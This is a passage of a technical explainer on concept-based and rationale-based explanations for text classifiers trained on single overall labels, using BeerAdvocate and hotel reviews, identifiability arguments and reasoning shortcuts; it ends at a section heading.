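# Concept-based explanation of text classifiers trained with one label per text

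## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by concepts when each text has one label?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. It might sort news stories by topic, or product reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn words into numbers and use layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each class. There is far too much arithmetic for anyone to find the reasons for a prediction by reading it. One way to make the reasons visible is to explain predictions by concepts, which are meanings that recur across texts. The classifier picks out a few concepts, marks where each one occurs, and gives each a weight, so that a reader can see how they combine to produce the prediction. In many systems, people define the concepts in advance and label examples of them. Some models instead learn from texts that have only one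 label each, and have to find the concepts themselves.

Concept-based explanations are usually tested on beer reviews. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) includes a typical one. The reviewer describes a "hazy straw color" under a fluffy white head, a funky, tart aroma of sour apples and lemons, a bright, green taste with oak and wet straw, and a light, crisp body. The review ends by calling the beer absolutely fantastic. Appearance, aroma, taste and palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth) are *aspects*, sides of the subject that people name and may rate separately. The review covers all four but has a single overall label, "positive".

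### Three explanations of one prediction

Suppose a classifier correctly predicts that this review is positive. One way to explain the prediction is to give every word an importance score. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describe how to compute such scores from the network's gradients (how much the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly) or with related attribution methods. "Fantastic" might score 0.41, "amazingly" 0.22, "crisp" 0.09 and "the" roughly zero. These figures are invented, but real output looks similar. The reader learns which words mattered but still has to work out that "apples" and "lemons" belong together, or whether the smell counted for more than the body.

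Another way is to show a *rationale*, the part of a text that a model selects and uses alone to make its prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. For the tart beer, "an absolutely fantastic beer" would meet both requirements, since it is short and anyone who reads it will guess the label. But it leaves out all the reviewer's reasons for liking the beer.

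A concept-based model selects several pieces of text and shows what each adds. Its output for the same review might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Concept | Selected words | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "initially fluffy white head" | +0.3 |
| 2 | "amazingly funky and tart aroma" | +0.9 |
| 3 | "lots of lemons and apples" | +0.7 |
| 4 | "somewhat light and crisp" | +0.1 |
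| 5 | "an absolutely fantastic beer" | +1.4 |

The contributions sum to 3.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 97%. Because the contributions are added together, a reader who dislikes sour smells can remove concept 2 and see that the remaining 2.5 still gives about 92%. The model numbers the concepts but doesn't name them. A person chooses a name, such as "aroma" for concept 2, after reading what the model selected for that concept in many reviews, and may find that no name fits.

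A *concept* is a recurring meaning that a model detects across texts and uses to predict. It may coincide with an aspect, or it may be a meaning such as "strong praise", which appears under every aspect. An *excerpt* is a run of consecutive words that the model selects as evidence for a concept or a prediction. The model represents this selection as a *mask*, a vector with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. A text of $T$ words has one mask in $\{0,1\}^T$ for each of the $K$ concepts, and multiplying the text by the mask for concept $k$ blanks out everything except that concept's excerpt.

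The literature uses these words more loosely. Antognini and Faltings use "concept" both for the recurring meaning and for the particular string of words in one review. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, distinguish the two. In their news example, the excerpts "the government said" and "made official what" come from different articles but belong to one concept, which a reader would call politics. EDUCE uses an excerpt to determine whether its concept is present, records the result as 1 or 0, and predicts the label from these values alone. An excerpt in EDUCE is not a rationale, because the final prediction doesn't directly use its words. In ConRAT, the model that Antognini and Faltings propose, the predictor takes the excerpts as input, and together they form one rationale with several parts.

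### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Importance scores usually come from a separate procedure run on a trained classifier. Sun and colleagues call such explanations post hoc. They call an explanation joint when the explaining component is trained together with the classifier, as in rationale and concept models.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, argue for building the explanation into the model. They say that post-hoc methods have limited access to the model, either through its gradients or through its outputs on test queries, and can give contradictory explanations for two nearly identical inputs. They concede that post-hoc methods may be the only option for a model that is already trained.

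Their alternative starts from linear regression, $f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i x_i+\theta_0$. People can read such a model because each input $x_i$ is something observable, each coefficient $\theta_i$ gives a signed contribution, and the contributions add up without mixing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the raw inputs with a small number $K$ of concepts and let the coefficients vary with the input:

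$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this particular input. Each contribution in the beer table could be one such product. If the weights can change freely between inputs, the formula constrains almost nothing, and the model is as opaque as any other deep network. Training therefore includes a penalty that pushes the model to behave like a linear one near each input, with weights that change slowly. Even then, the design guarantees only that the prediction passes through the concepts. Separate evidence is needed for *faithfulness*, which means that the explanation shows a reader what the model actually used.

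Building word selection into a model also makes training harder. Training a neural network uses gradients, which measure how the error would change if each internal number changed slightly, to adjust those numbers and reduce the error. But a word is either in the mask or out of it, so raising its score from 0.61 to 0.62 usually leaves the mask and the error unchanged. The gradient is then zero and can't be used to adjust the score.

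One remedy is the policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE. Lei and colleagues sample a few masks $z$, measure the cost of each, and use the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)]=\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)]$$

to shift probability towards the masks that cost less. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, which slows learning, as Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, point out. Their straight-through Gumbel-Softmax is the other common remedy. It adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest one when the model predicts, then substitutes a smooth approximation of that choice when training computes the gradient. The gradient thus belongs to a slightly different function from the one the model ran. A temperature setting controls the approximation, and according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) a lower temperature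 brings less bias and more variance. EDUCE relies on sampling with a reinforcement signal, ConRAT on the straight-through method.

### What the training labels contain

What a model can find depends on the annotations that come with its training texts. In the sparsest case, each text has only an *overall label*, which is "positive" for the tart beer example.

*Aspect labels* give a separate rating or class for each aspect of the beer. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reproduces a review rated 0.6 for appearance, which counts as positive, but 0.4 for aroma and 0.3 for palate, which both count as negative. The reviewer liked the white cap on the beer, complained of faded hops and metallic notes, and poured the rest away after two sips. A single overall label could not record these differences. But each aspect label still applies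 to the whole text, so it doesn't show which words concern the aroma, for example.

Annotators can give that hint by marking the words about aroma in the training texts, or by recording which concepts occur in each text. Lei and colleagues contrast their method with earlier classifiers that learn from such human-marked rationales. Concept bottleneck models, which compute concept scores and predict from those scores alone, traditionally need concept labels too.

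Papers use the word "supervised" in different senses. Antognini and Faltings call ConRAT's rivals supervised because each trains separately on the ratings for each aspect, while ConRAT trains once on the overall rating. But Lei and colleagues, whose model is one of those rivals, describe its selection of rationales as "entirely unsupervised", since nobody shows the model which words to pick. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) uses "unsupervised" in the same way. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) also counts training on aspect ratings as unsupervised if no sentences are labelled. These papers all describe the same training data, so a plain division into supervised and unsupervised models, such as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adopts, is too coarse to resolve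 the difference.

Most of the "supervised" baselines in this literature are trained with aspect labels but no annotated excerpts. For example, they are given the reviewer's aroma rating but not which words in the review discuss aroma. If a model trained on overall labels finds those words more accurately than these baselines, the result doesn't show that a single label can replace human annotation of the text, because none of the models compared were trained with such annotation.

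### The BeerAdvocate reviews

Most of the evidence comes from one collection of 1,586,259 BeerAdvocate reviews, which McAuley and colleagues gathered. The reviews are by 33,387 users and cover 66,051 beers. Each has free text and five ratings, for look, smell, taste, feel and overall. (Later papers mostly use appearance, aroma and palate for look, smell and feel.) One of their examples, a Californian ale called Partridge in a Pear Tree, has 4.5 for feel and smell and 4 for everything else. The five ratings suit this question well because a researcher can train one model on the overall rating and another on the aroma rating, then compare the two on the same reviews.

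The ratings for a beer are correlated, however. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and overall. To keep this from affecting their model, they selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which its rating was less predictable from the others. Antognini and Faltings sampled 60,000 reviews without any such filter, arguing that this reflects how real ratings behave. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* warns that two versions of the benchmark exist and that the raw one contains many spurious correlations. Scores from papers that used different versions should not be compared directly.

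To test whether a model finds the right words, researchers need to know which words are right. McAuley and colleagues first paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to assign sentences to aspects. The workers agreed with the researchers' own labels in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is random labelling and 1 is full agreement. The team then recruited two people who could answer simple questions about beer. They independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.93. So people need some knowledge of beer to label these aspects reliably.

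Later papers use 994 of the annotated reviews, and only for testing. Lei and colleagues chose their best training run by its score on separate reviews without sentence labels. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), which also tests on beer reviews, doesn't use the annotations to tune its settings either.

Three standard metrics measure agreement with these annotations. *Precision* is the share of the selected words that people also marked for the aspect. *Recall* is the share of the marked words that the model selected. *F1* combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it is low if either is low. Suppose a model selects 20 words for aroma, the annotators marked 40, and 10 words are in both sets. Precision is then 10/20, or 50%, recall is 10/40, or 25%, and F1 is $2\times0.5\times0.25/0.75$, or about 33%.

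Whether 33% is good depends on what scores were possible. The annotators marked whole sentences, while the models select words, a mismatch that Lei and colleagues acknowledge. If 40 words are marked and a model can select only 20, its recall can't exceed 50% and its F1 can't exceed 67%. With a limit of ten words, the highest possible F1 is 40%. The reviews that Antognini and Faltings used average 184 words, and a word picked at random from a review of that length would be one of the 40 marked words about 22% of the time. Precision on its own also favors models that select few words, since a model that selects a single word from a marked sentence scores 100%.

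### Requirements for a concept

Annotations can only test a model against aspects that somebody has already listed. A model that has to find its own concepts needs a standard during training too, and text researchers adopted one from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who propose three requirements as a reasonable minimum. *Fidelity* means that describing an input by its concepts should preserve the relevant information. *Diversity* means that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe an input. *Grounding* means that people should be able to understand each concept immediately.

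In their experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola encourage fidelity by training the network to rebuild the input from its concepts, which penalizes concept sets that lose too much information. They encourage diversity by pushing most concept values towards zero on any given input. For grounding, they display the training examples in which a concept is strongest and leave viewers to interpret it. On images of handwritten digits, one concept was associated with diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. They acknowledge that grounding is more subjective, and no term in their training objective measures it.

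Antognini and Faltings changed the fidelity requirement when they applied the requirements to text. Their training rewards excerpts that predict the label, whether or not the review could be reconstructed from them. With a single overall label, "relevant information" therefore means whatever helps distinguish a positive review from a negative one, and the smell of the beer counts only to the extent that it helps do so. Each excerpt easily meets the grounding requirement on its own, because any ten consecutive words from a review are readable. But grounding also requires the excerpts for any one concept to be about the same thing across thousands of reviews, which is harder to achieve and which a reader who sees one explanation at a time cannot check.

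## How much can one overall label reveal about several concepts?

If two models give every review the same probability of being positive, training on overall labels gives no reason to choose one over the other, even if one attributes the prediction to the beer's smell and the other to its color. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. Some parts of a concept explanation are identifiable, while others depend on the model's design or on the random numbers used to start its training.

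### Two explanations of the same label

Suppose a review praises a beer's appearance, aroma and taste. Model A gives these concepts contributions of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, while model B gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0. Both sets sum to 2.0, which the logistic function turns into an 88% probability of the label "positive", so both models fit that label equally well. But aroma counts four times as much as appearance in model A and only a ninth as much in model B.

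If we add a review that discusses only the aroma, in much the same words, A gives it a 69% probability of a positive label and B gives it 52%. One label is still weak evidence, but a hundred such reviews would usually distinguish A from B, since A implies about 69 positive labels and B about 52.

More generally, let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if review $i$ mentions concept $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_k$ be the contribution of that concept. The predictions depend on the contributions only through the sums $\sum_k x_{ik}c_k$. These sums determine every contribution unless some column of the table $x$ is a linear combination of the others. For example, if reviewers always mention appearance and aroma together, those two columns are identical, and the labels determine only the pair's total contribution of 1.0.

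This argument assumes that the aroma passages in both reviews count as one concept, but a model that finds its own concepts has to learn that too. Model B could assign the aroma passage in the short review to concept 1, which it used for appearance in the longer one. The contribution would then be 0.9 and the probability 71%, almost the same as A's 69%. B would fit both kinds of review about as well as A, but its concept 1 would cover appearance in some reviews and aroma in others.

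Even a model that starts from the right concepts can change them without changing its predictions:

| Version of model A | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | appearance 0.2, aroma 0.8, taste 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reordered | taste 1.0, appearance 0.2, aroma 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Merged | appearance with aroma 1.0, taste 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Split | appearance 0.2, aroma 0.8, fruity taste 0.6, sour taste 0.4 | 2.0 |

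Reordering the concepts is harmless, because a person names them only after reading their excerpts. Merging or splitting them changes what the reader learns. A model can merge appearance and aroma without predicting any worse if its predictor receives the selected words, since the predictor can still assign 0.2 to a passage about looks and 0.8 to one about smell. A predictor that receives only a 1 or a 0 for each concept could not make that distinction after a merger, so its predictions would get worse unless the two aspects always occurred together.

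### Concepts with no effect, and concepts that move together

*Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) reproduces a beer review that begins with the reviewer at an all-day birthday party at three in the afternoon. The occasion for drinking could well be a recurring concept in such reviews. But suppose that, once the model has accounted for the other concepts, reviewers at parties are just as likely as other reviewers to give a positive rating. The best contribution for "occasion" is then zero, and the loss stays the same whichever words the model selects for it. The model therefore can't learn such a concept from the label, however often it occurs.

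The same problem can affect an aspect that matters. If every review mentions appearance, a score that records only whether it is mentioned will always be 1 and carry no information. The label can help only if the model also captures whether the reviewer liked the appearance.

When aspects are correlated, one overall label can only partly separate them. Antognini, Musat and Faltings report an average correlation of 71.8% between the ratings for the four beer aspects, excluding the overall rating, and a maximum of 73.4%. For five aspects in 140,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, the average is 63.0% and the maximum 86.5%. A drinker who likes the smell of a beer usually likes its taste, so a model that reads only the aroma passages can predict the overall label fairly well. Only reviews in which the aroma and taste ratings differ help to separate the two aspects.

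If the aspect ratings were known, separating their effects on the overall rating would mostly be a matter of sample size. In an ordinary linear regression, four predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.718 require about 2.7 times as many reviews as uncorrelated ones for equally precise coefficients. A collection of 1.6 million reviews is easily large enough. But a concept model also has to find the aspects, which is harder. If it treats a sentence about taste as evidence for aroma, its prediction barely changes, so training does little to correct the mistake. Antognini and colleagues raise a related criticism of rationale models that explain one rating at a time, which is that they rely on low correlations between ratings. Lei and colleagues filtered their reviews for this reason.

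### Sentence sentiment from review labels

Before concept models existed, researchers had tried to infer the labels of parts from the label of the whole. One approach is *multiple-instance learning*, in which only groups of items, called bags, have labels. For example, if the bag is a review and the items are its sentences, the task is to work out which sentences are positive and which are negative from the review's overall label.

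Kotzias, Denil and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning*, assume that a review's label is the average of its sentence scores and that similar sentences deserve similar scores. Their training objective adds a penalty for each assumption:

$$J=\sum_{i,j}W(x_i,x_j)\,(y_i-y_j)^2+\lambda\sum_{g}\Big(\frac{1}{|G_g|}\sum_{i\in G_g}y_i-s_g\Big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, $W$ measures how similar two sentences are, $G_g$ is the set of sentences in review $g$, and $s_g$ is that review's label. The similarity penalty would be zero if every sentence had the same score, and the averaging penalty would be zero if every sentence had the label of its own review. Using both penalties rules out these two solutions. A complaint about the plot in a favorable film review resembles complaints in many unfavorable ones, so the similarity penalty lowers its score.

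Kotzias and colleagues trained their method on 25,000 labelled film reviews and tested it on half of the 2,000 sentences they had labelled by hand. It classified 85.5% correctly, against 84.5% for an existing tool trained on data with a sentiment label for every phrase. With only 1,000 test sentences, the one-point difference could be chance, but the method matched the tool without needing phrase labels.

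Equal averaging ignores the fact that some sentences matter more than others. In *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, Angelidis and Lapata (2017) replace it with learned weights. Their network, MILNET, applies one shared classifier to every segment of a review and computes the review's class probabilities as $p_d=\sum_i a_i p_i$, where $p_i$ holds the probabilities for segment $i$ and $a_i$ is its weight. On sentences from Yelp reviews, MILNET reached an F1 of 63.4%, against 56.2% for a similar network trained on labelled segments. On film reviews divided into clauses, the network trained on segment labels scored higher, 63.0% to 59.9%. Angelidis and Lapata caution that the two are not directly comparable, because MILNET had about 250,000 labelled documents and the other network had only one or two thousand labelled segments. MILNET also used some segment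 labels to set the thresholds between negative, neutral and positive. Using plain averaging instead of learned weights lowered F1 on film-review sentences from about 60% to about 46%.

These methods work partly because sentences and reviews can be rated on the same scale, from negative to positive. The review labels show which end is positive, and a phrase like "was horrible" is usually negative wherever it occurs. Aspects, such as food and service, have no such link to the label. In a two-star restaurant review that Angelidis and Lapata reproduce, the burger and fries were good, the chocolate shake was divine and the drive-thru was horrible. Multiple-instance learning can separate the drive-thru from the food because the reviewer disliked one and liked the other. If the drive-thru had been excellent too, the star rating would provide no basis for grouping it separately from the shake.

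Even the sentiment of individual items cannot be learned from some combinations of bags and labels. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) gives a simple example in which a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item, and every bag contains both a positive and a negative item. Every bag is then labelled "positive", so the labels cannot be used to tell the two types of item apart. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, prove that the error on individual items can be estimated without item labels, but only under the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution. The 2011 paper considers even approximate independence within a bag implausible, because a bag usually describes one complex object. This description fits a beer review, whose sentences are all by one reviewer about one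 beer.

### Aspect ratings from overall ratings

To recover aspects, Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010), in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, added information about what the aspects are. They gave a program a few seed words for each of seven hotel aspects, such as "price" and "worth" for value or "suite" and "bed" for room. The program assigns each sentence to the aspect with which it shares the most words, adds words that are strongly associated with that aspect to the list, and repeats. A regression model then explains the overall rating $r_d$ of review $d$:

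$$r_d\sim N\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_{di}\,s_{di},\ \delta^2\Big),\qquad s_{di}=\sum_j\beta_{ij}W_{dij}$$

$W_{dij}$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the part of review $d$ about aspect $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the sentiment of that word when it describes that aspect. The hidden rating for the aspect, $s_{di}$, is the sum of $\beta_{ij}W_{dij}$ over all words. The weight $\alpha_{di}$ is the importance the reviewer gave that aspect, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The overall rating varies around the weighted sum of the aspect ratings with variance $\delta^2$.

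The word sentiments $\beta$ are the same for all reviews, so data from thousands of reviews can constrain them. The weights $\alpha$ differ for each review. Even if the seven aspect ratings were known, the overall rating and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 would give only two equations for seven weights. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that all reviewers' weights come from one multivariate normal distribution, and this assumption determines the weights where the review's own data do not.

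Reviews were also too short for the method. Only 780 of them covered all seven aspects, so Wang and colleagues combined the reviews of each hotel into one long text, with averaged ratings, and obtained 1,850 texts. They compared the hidden ratings with the aspect ratings that guests had actually given. For reference, they trained standard regression models on the overall ratings and on the aspect ratings:

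| Model | Ratings used in training | Correlation of aspect ratings within a hotel | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | overall | 0.294 | 0.591 |
| Latent aspect rating analysis | overall, plus seed words | 0.464 | 0.896 |
| Regression | each aspect | 0.557 | 0.306 |

The latent model ranked a hotel's strengths and weaknesses much better than ordinary regression on overall ratings did, but it predicted their star ratings less accurately. It could also get the ranking badly wrong. For the Eurostars Grand Marina Hotel, it rated the room 4.4 and the location 4.1, while guests rated them 3.8 and 4.9. The comparison with regression slightly favors the latent model, because Wang and colleagues tested it on the same hotels whose overall ratings they had used to fit it, but tested the regressions on held-out hotels.

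A year later, *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision* (Wang, Lu and Zhai, 2011) replaced the seed words with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. Wang and colleagues measured how far the discovered word groups were from reference aspects, so lower scores are better. With seven topics, a standard topic model trained without ratings scored 5.7 and the new model scored 5.8. A third model, which predicted the overall rating directly from the topics, scored 14.9. According to Wang and colleagues, its topics favored words that express sentiment over words that describe content. With 21 topics, the new model scored 11.2 and the standard one 12.7, so the ratings helped somewhat.

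The reference aspects behind these scores came from a standard topic model with keywords, so the scores may favor models of that kind. Still, the overall rating contributed little to finding the aspects, and using it in the most direct way made them worse. Wang and colleagues also used keywords when they tested the predicted aspect ratings, because the discovered aspects had to match TripAdvisor's seven.

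### When a model is certain to find the right concepts

Work on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, treats the same problem more formally. In these systems a network recognises concepts in the input and a fixed rule computes the label from them. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong set of concepts that still yields the right labels. In the notation of *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), it arises from a relabelling $\alpha$ of the concepts $c$ that leaves the output of the rule $\beta$ unchanged:

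$$\beta(\alpha(c))=\beta(c)$$

If a car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a network can confuse the two and still predict "stop" every time. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries. In its example, a network learns four digits from addition constraints, and swapping the digits 1 and 2 violates none of the constraints.

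Concept models for text have to learn both the concepts and the rule that turns them into a label. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Under its definition, a model is correct if each learned concept matches one true concept, possibly in a different order or with renamed values, and the final layer adjusts for these differences. Any other model that fits the labels as well as possible has taken a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The paper's main example is deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are exactly 64 shortcuts if the rule is known and about 100,000 if the model also has to learn it.

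Their theorem gives conditions that rule out all shortcuts. Each input must have only one correct set of concept values, and each set of concept values only one correct label. The final layer must also satisfy extremality, which means that when two sets of concept values lead to different labels, mixing them never makes the model more confident than it is with whichever set gives the higher confidence alone. A shortcut is *deterministic* if it assigns a single set of learned values to each set of true values and a single label to each set of learned values. If the assumptions above hold and the task admits no deterministic shortcut, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the right concepts and the right rule.

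Beer reviews don't meet these conditions. Two people can give a beer the same ratings for look, smell, taste and feel but different overall ratings, because they care about different things. The merged and split versions of model A also show that different sets of concepts can fit the labels equally well. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so a model may still find the right concepts in reviews, but fitting the labels well doesn't guarantee it. The other identifiability results that Bortolotti and colleagues survey mostly concern continuous concepts, or data from several environments.

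In their experiments, all on images, how well a model identified the digits depended heavily on the label. When the label was the sum of the two digits, a concept bottleneck model without concept labels scored 0.98 F1 on the labels and 0.99 on the digits. When the label was only odd or even, it scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the digits. On the same odd-or-even task, the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola scored 0.99 on the labels and 0.49 on the digits, even though its training included a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image. A positive or negative review label also has only two values, and many different opinions about a beer can produce either one.

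Shortcuts can also cause wrong predictions on new data. In another test, the training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit such data by reducing each digit to odd or even and subtracting the second value from the first, which gives wrong answers only on the missing pairs. Without extra supervision, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 F1 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the missing ones. Labels for every concept raised the score on missing pairs to 0.40, and also training the final layer on the correct rule raised it to 0.97. Concept labels were not enough because the final layer can use either of two strongly correlated concepts in place of the other, as it can with taste and aroma.

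*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides software that counts a task's shortcuts before training. The count depends on the rule that links concepts to labels, and nobody has such a rule for beer reviews. A few labelled examples may help more. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) finds that a single labelled image of each digit is enough to decide between concept assignments that fit the labels equally well. Seed words play a similar role in hotel reviews. When nothing distinguishes the candidates, a model should spread its probability evenly over them, according to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*. A model that shows the reader one excerpt per concept doesn't express that uncertainty.

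### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Concept models for text use assumptions about what concepts look like to make up for missing concept labels. A *diversity* assumption penalizes concepts that select the same words or have similar internal representations, as two of the penalties in ConRAT's training do. This keeps the five concepts from all selecting "an absolutely fantastic beer". *Sparsity* limits how many words or concepts the model can use, so that one concept can't cover the whole review, but without diversity it would favor that same short phrase.

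*Contiguity* requires a concept's words to be next to each other. Wang and colleagues noticed in 2011 that their topic model couldn't attach a word like "nice" to the right aspect, because it ignored word order. When they assigned each whole sentence to one aspect and reran the rating analysis, the correlation of aspect ratings within a hotel rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and the mean squared error fell from 1.59 to 0.95. In early experiments with ConRAT, Antognini and Faltings let the model choose words more freely and only encouraged it to keep them together. The results were much worse, and they suspect that there were too many constraints to satisfy with the label as the only strong signal.

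A model could satisfy all three assumptions without identifying any aspects. For example, it could always take ten words from the beginning of the review for concept 1, ten from a little further on for concept 2, and so on. Its excerpts would be short, contiguous and free of overlap. They might match the aspects in the review of the tart beer, which moves from appearance through aroma, taste and body to a verdict, but they would not match in a review that started with the taste. Antognini and Faltings acknowledge that their training objective does not prevent the model from learning spurious correlations.

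To group "a faint smell of hops" with "amazingly funky and tart aroma", a model needs knowledge of language, in this case that "smell" and "aroma" mean the same thing. Seed words supply this knowledge directly, and topic models extract it from words that occur together. Neural models can get it from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The source of the vectors matters. Kotzias and colleagues took their sentence vectors from a network trained to predict review sentiment, which suited their purpose. Such vectors would probably place "a wonderful aroma" closer to "a wonderful taste" than to "a faint, stale aroma", but a model that identifies aspects needs the two aroma phrases to be closer.

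## How do rationale models use a separate label for each aspect?

A *supervised rationale model* usually trains on the ratings for one aspect, such as aroma. The rating identifies the aspect and whether the reviewer liked it, but the model still has to find the words about that aspect. This method relies on passages about smell predicting the aroma rating better than any other passages do. Often they don't, and much of the work since 2016 tries to deal with this problem.

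### The generator and the encoder

Lei and colleagues divide the task between two networks. A *generator* selects words, and an *encoder*, which later papers call the predictor, estimates the rating from those words alone. The generator is a recurrent network, which goes through the review one word at a time and carries a running summary along. It reads in both directions and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. A mask $z$ drawn at random according to these probabilities has the cost

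$$\text{cost}(z,x,y)=\|\text{enc}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\|z\|+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review and $y$ is the true rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The third adds $\lambda_2$ each time the mask switches between selected and unselected words, which favors unbroken phrases. A policy gradient then makes masks with a lower total more likely, while the encoder learns to predict the rating better from the selected words.

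Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$ and tried values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. At 0.0003, ten consecutive words in the middle of a review incur a penalty of 0.003 for their length and 0.0012 for their two boundaries. Ten isolated words have twenty boundaries, which raises the total penalty to 0.015. An encoder that read whole reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to about half a star on a five-star scale, so scattered words would have to improve the prediction greatly to offset their penalty.

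The simpler version of the generator chooses each word independently. A second version takes its earlier choices into account, so it can learn to continue a phrase. On the aroma data, both versions picked poor rationales at first and improved after a few passes through the reviews. The second version learned faster, but its final rationales were only slightly better.

### Reviews whose ratings disagree

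Only the rating $y$ ties this training objective to an aspect, so when ratings are correlated, training does little to favor the right passage. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of reviews whose ratings were less correlated. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four. They then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors, stopping when the correlation within the chosen set began to rise sharply.

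A review that gives a beer 2 stars for aroma and 4.5 for everything else would qualify for the aroma set. A model that relies on the review's praise for the taste would predict the wrong aroma rating. The procedure didn't work well enough for taste, whose rating still had a correlation above 50% with the overall rating. Lei and colleagues therefore tested only appearance, aroma and palate, and most later papers do the same.

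Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replicated this setting with a different way of selecting words. Their generator gives each word two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and turns a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 into a mask value $h$:

$$k=\big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a},\qquad t=l+(r-l)\,k,\qquad h=\min(1,\max(0,t))$$

The first step produces a value between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range slightly at both ends, for example from $l=-0.1$ to $r=1.1$, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a=b=0.5$, about 16% of draws give exactly 0, 21% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. The model can thus drop a word completely, and training can still pass a gradient from the prediction error back to $a$ and $b$, without the noisy policy gradient. The probability of a 0 and the expected number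 of selected words both have exact formulas. Bastings and colleagues use the expected number to set a target share of the text, and an automatic penalty keeps the model to that share.

The table gives precision against the sentence annotations, with the share of words selected in brackets. These figures date from 2016 and 2019.

| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word pairs | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
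| Attention weights | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |
| The same model, rebuilt by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8% (13%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.5% (7%) |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1% (13%) | 96.8% (7%) | 89.8% (7%) |

Palate is the only aspect with a large improvement between the last two models. On the other two aspects, the rationales were already almost entirely inside the right sentences.

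Decorrelated subsets differ from the full collection in more than their correlations, which is another reason not to compare scores across the two. Selecting the reviews requires ratings for every aspect, so even a model trained only on aroma ratings depends on ratings for the other four. The selection also changes the balance of the classes. Antognini and colleagues count almost 13 positive ratings for every negative one in the full collection, but only 3.3 in a decorrelated version, where the average correlation between aspects is 27.2%. A table of precision scores doesn't show these differences, because papers usually test on the same annotated reviews whichever training set they used.

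### The words left out

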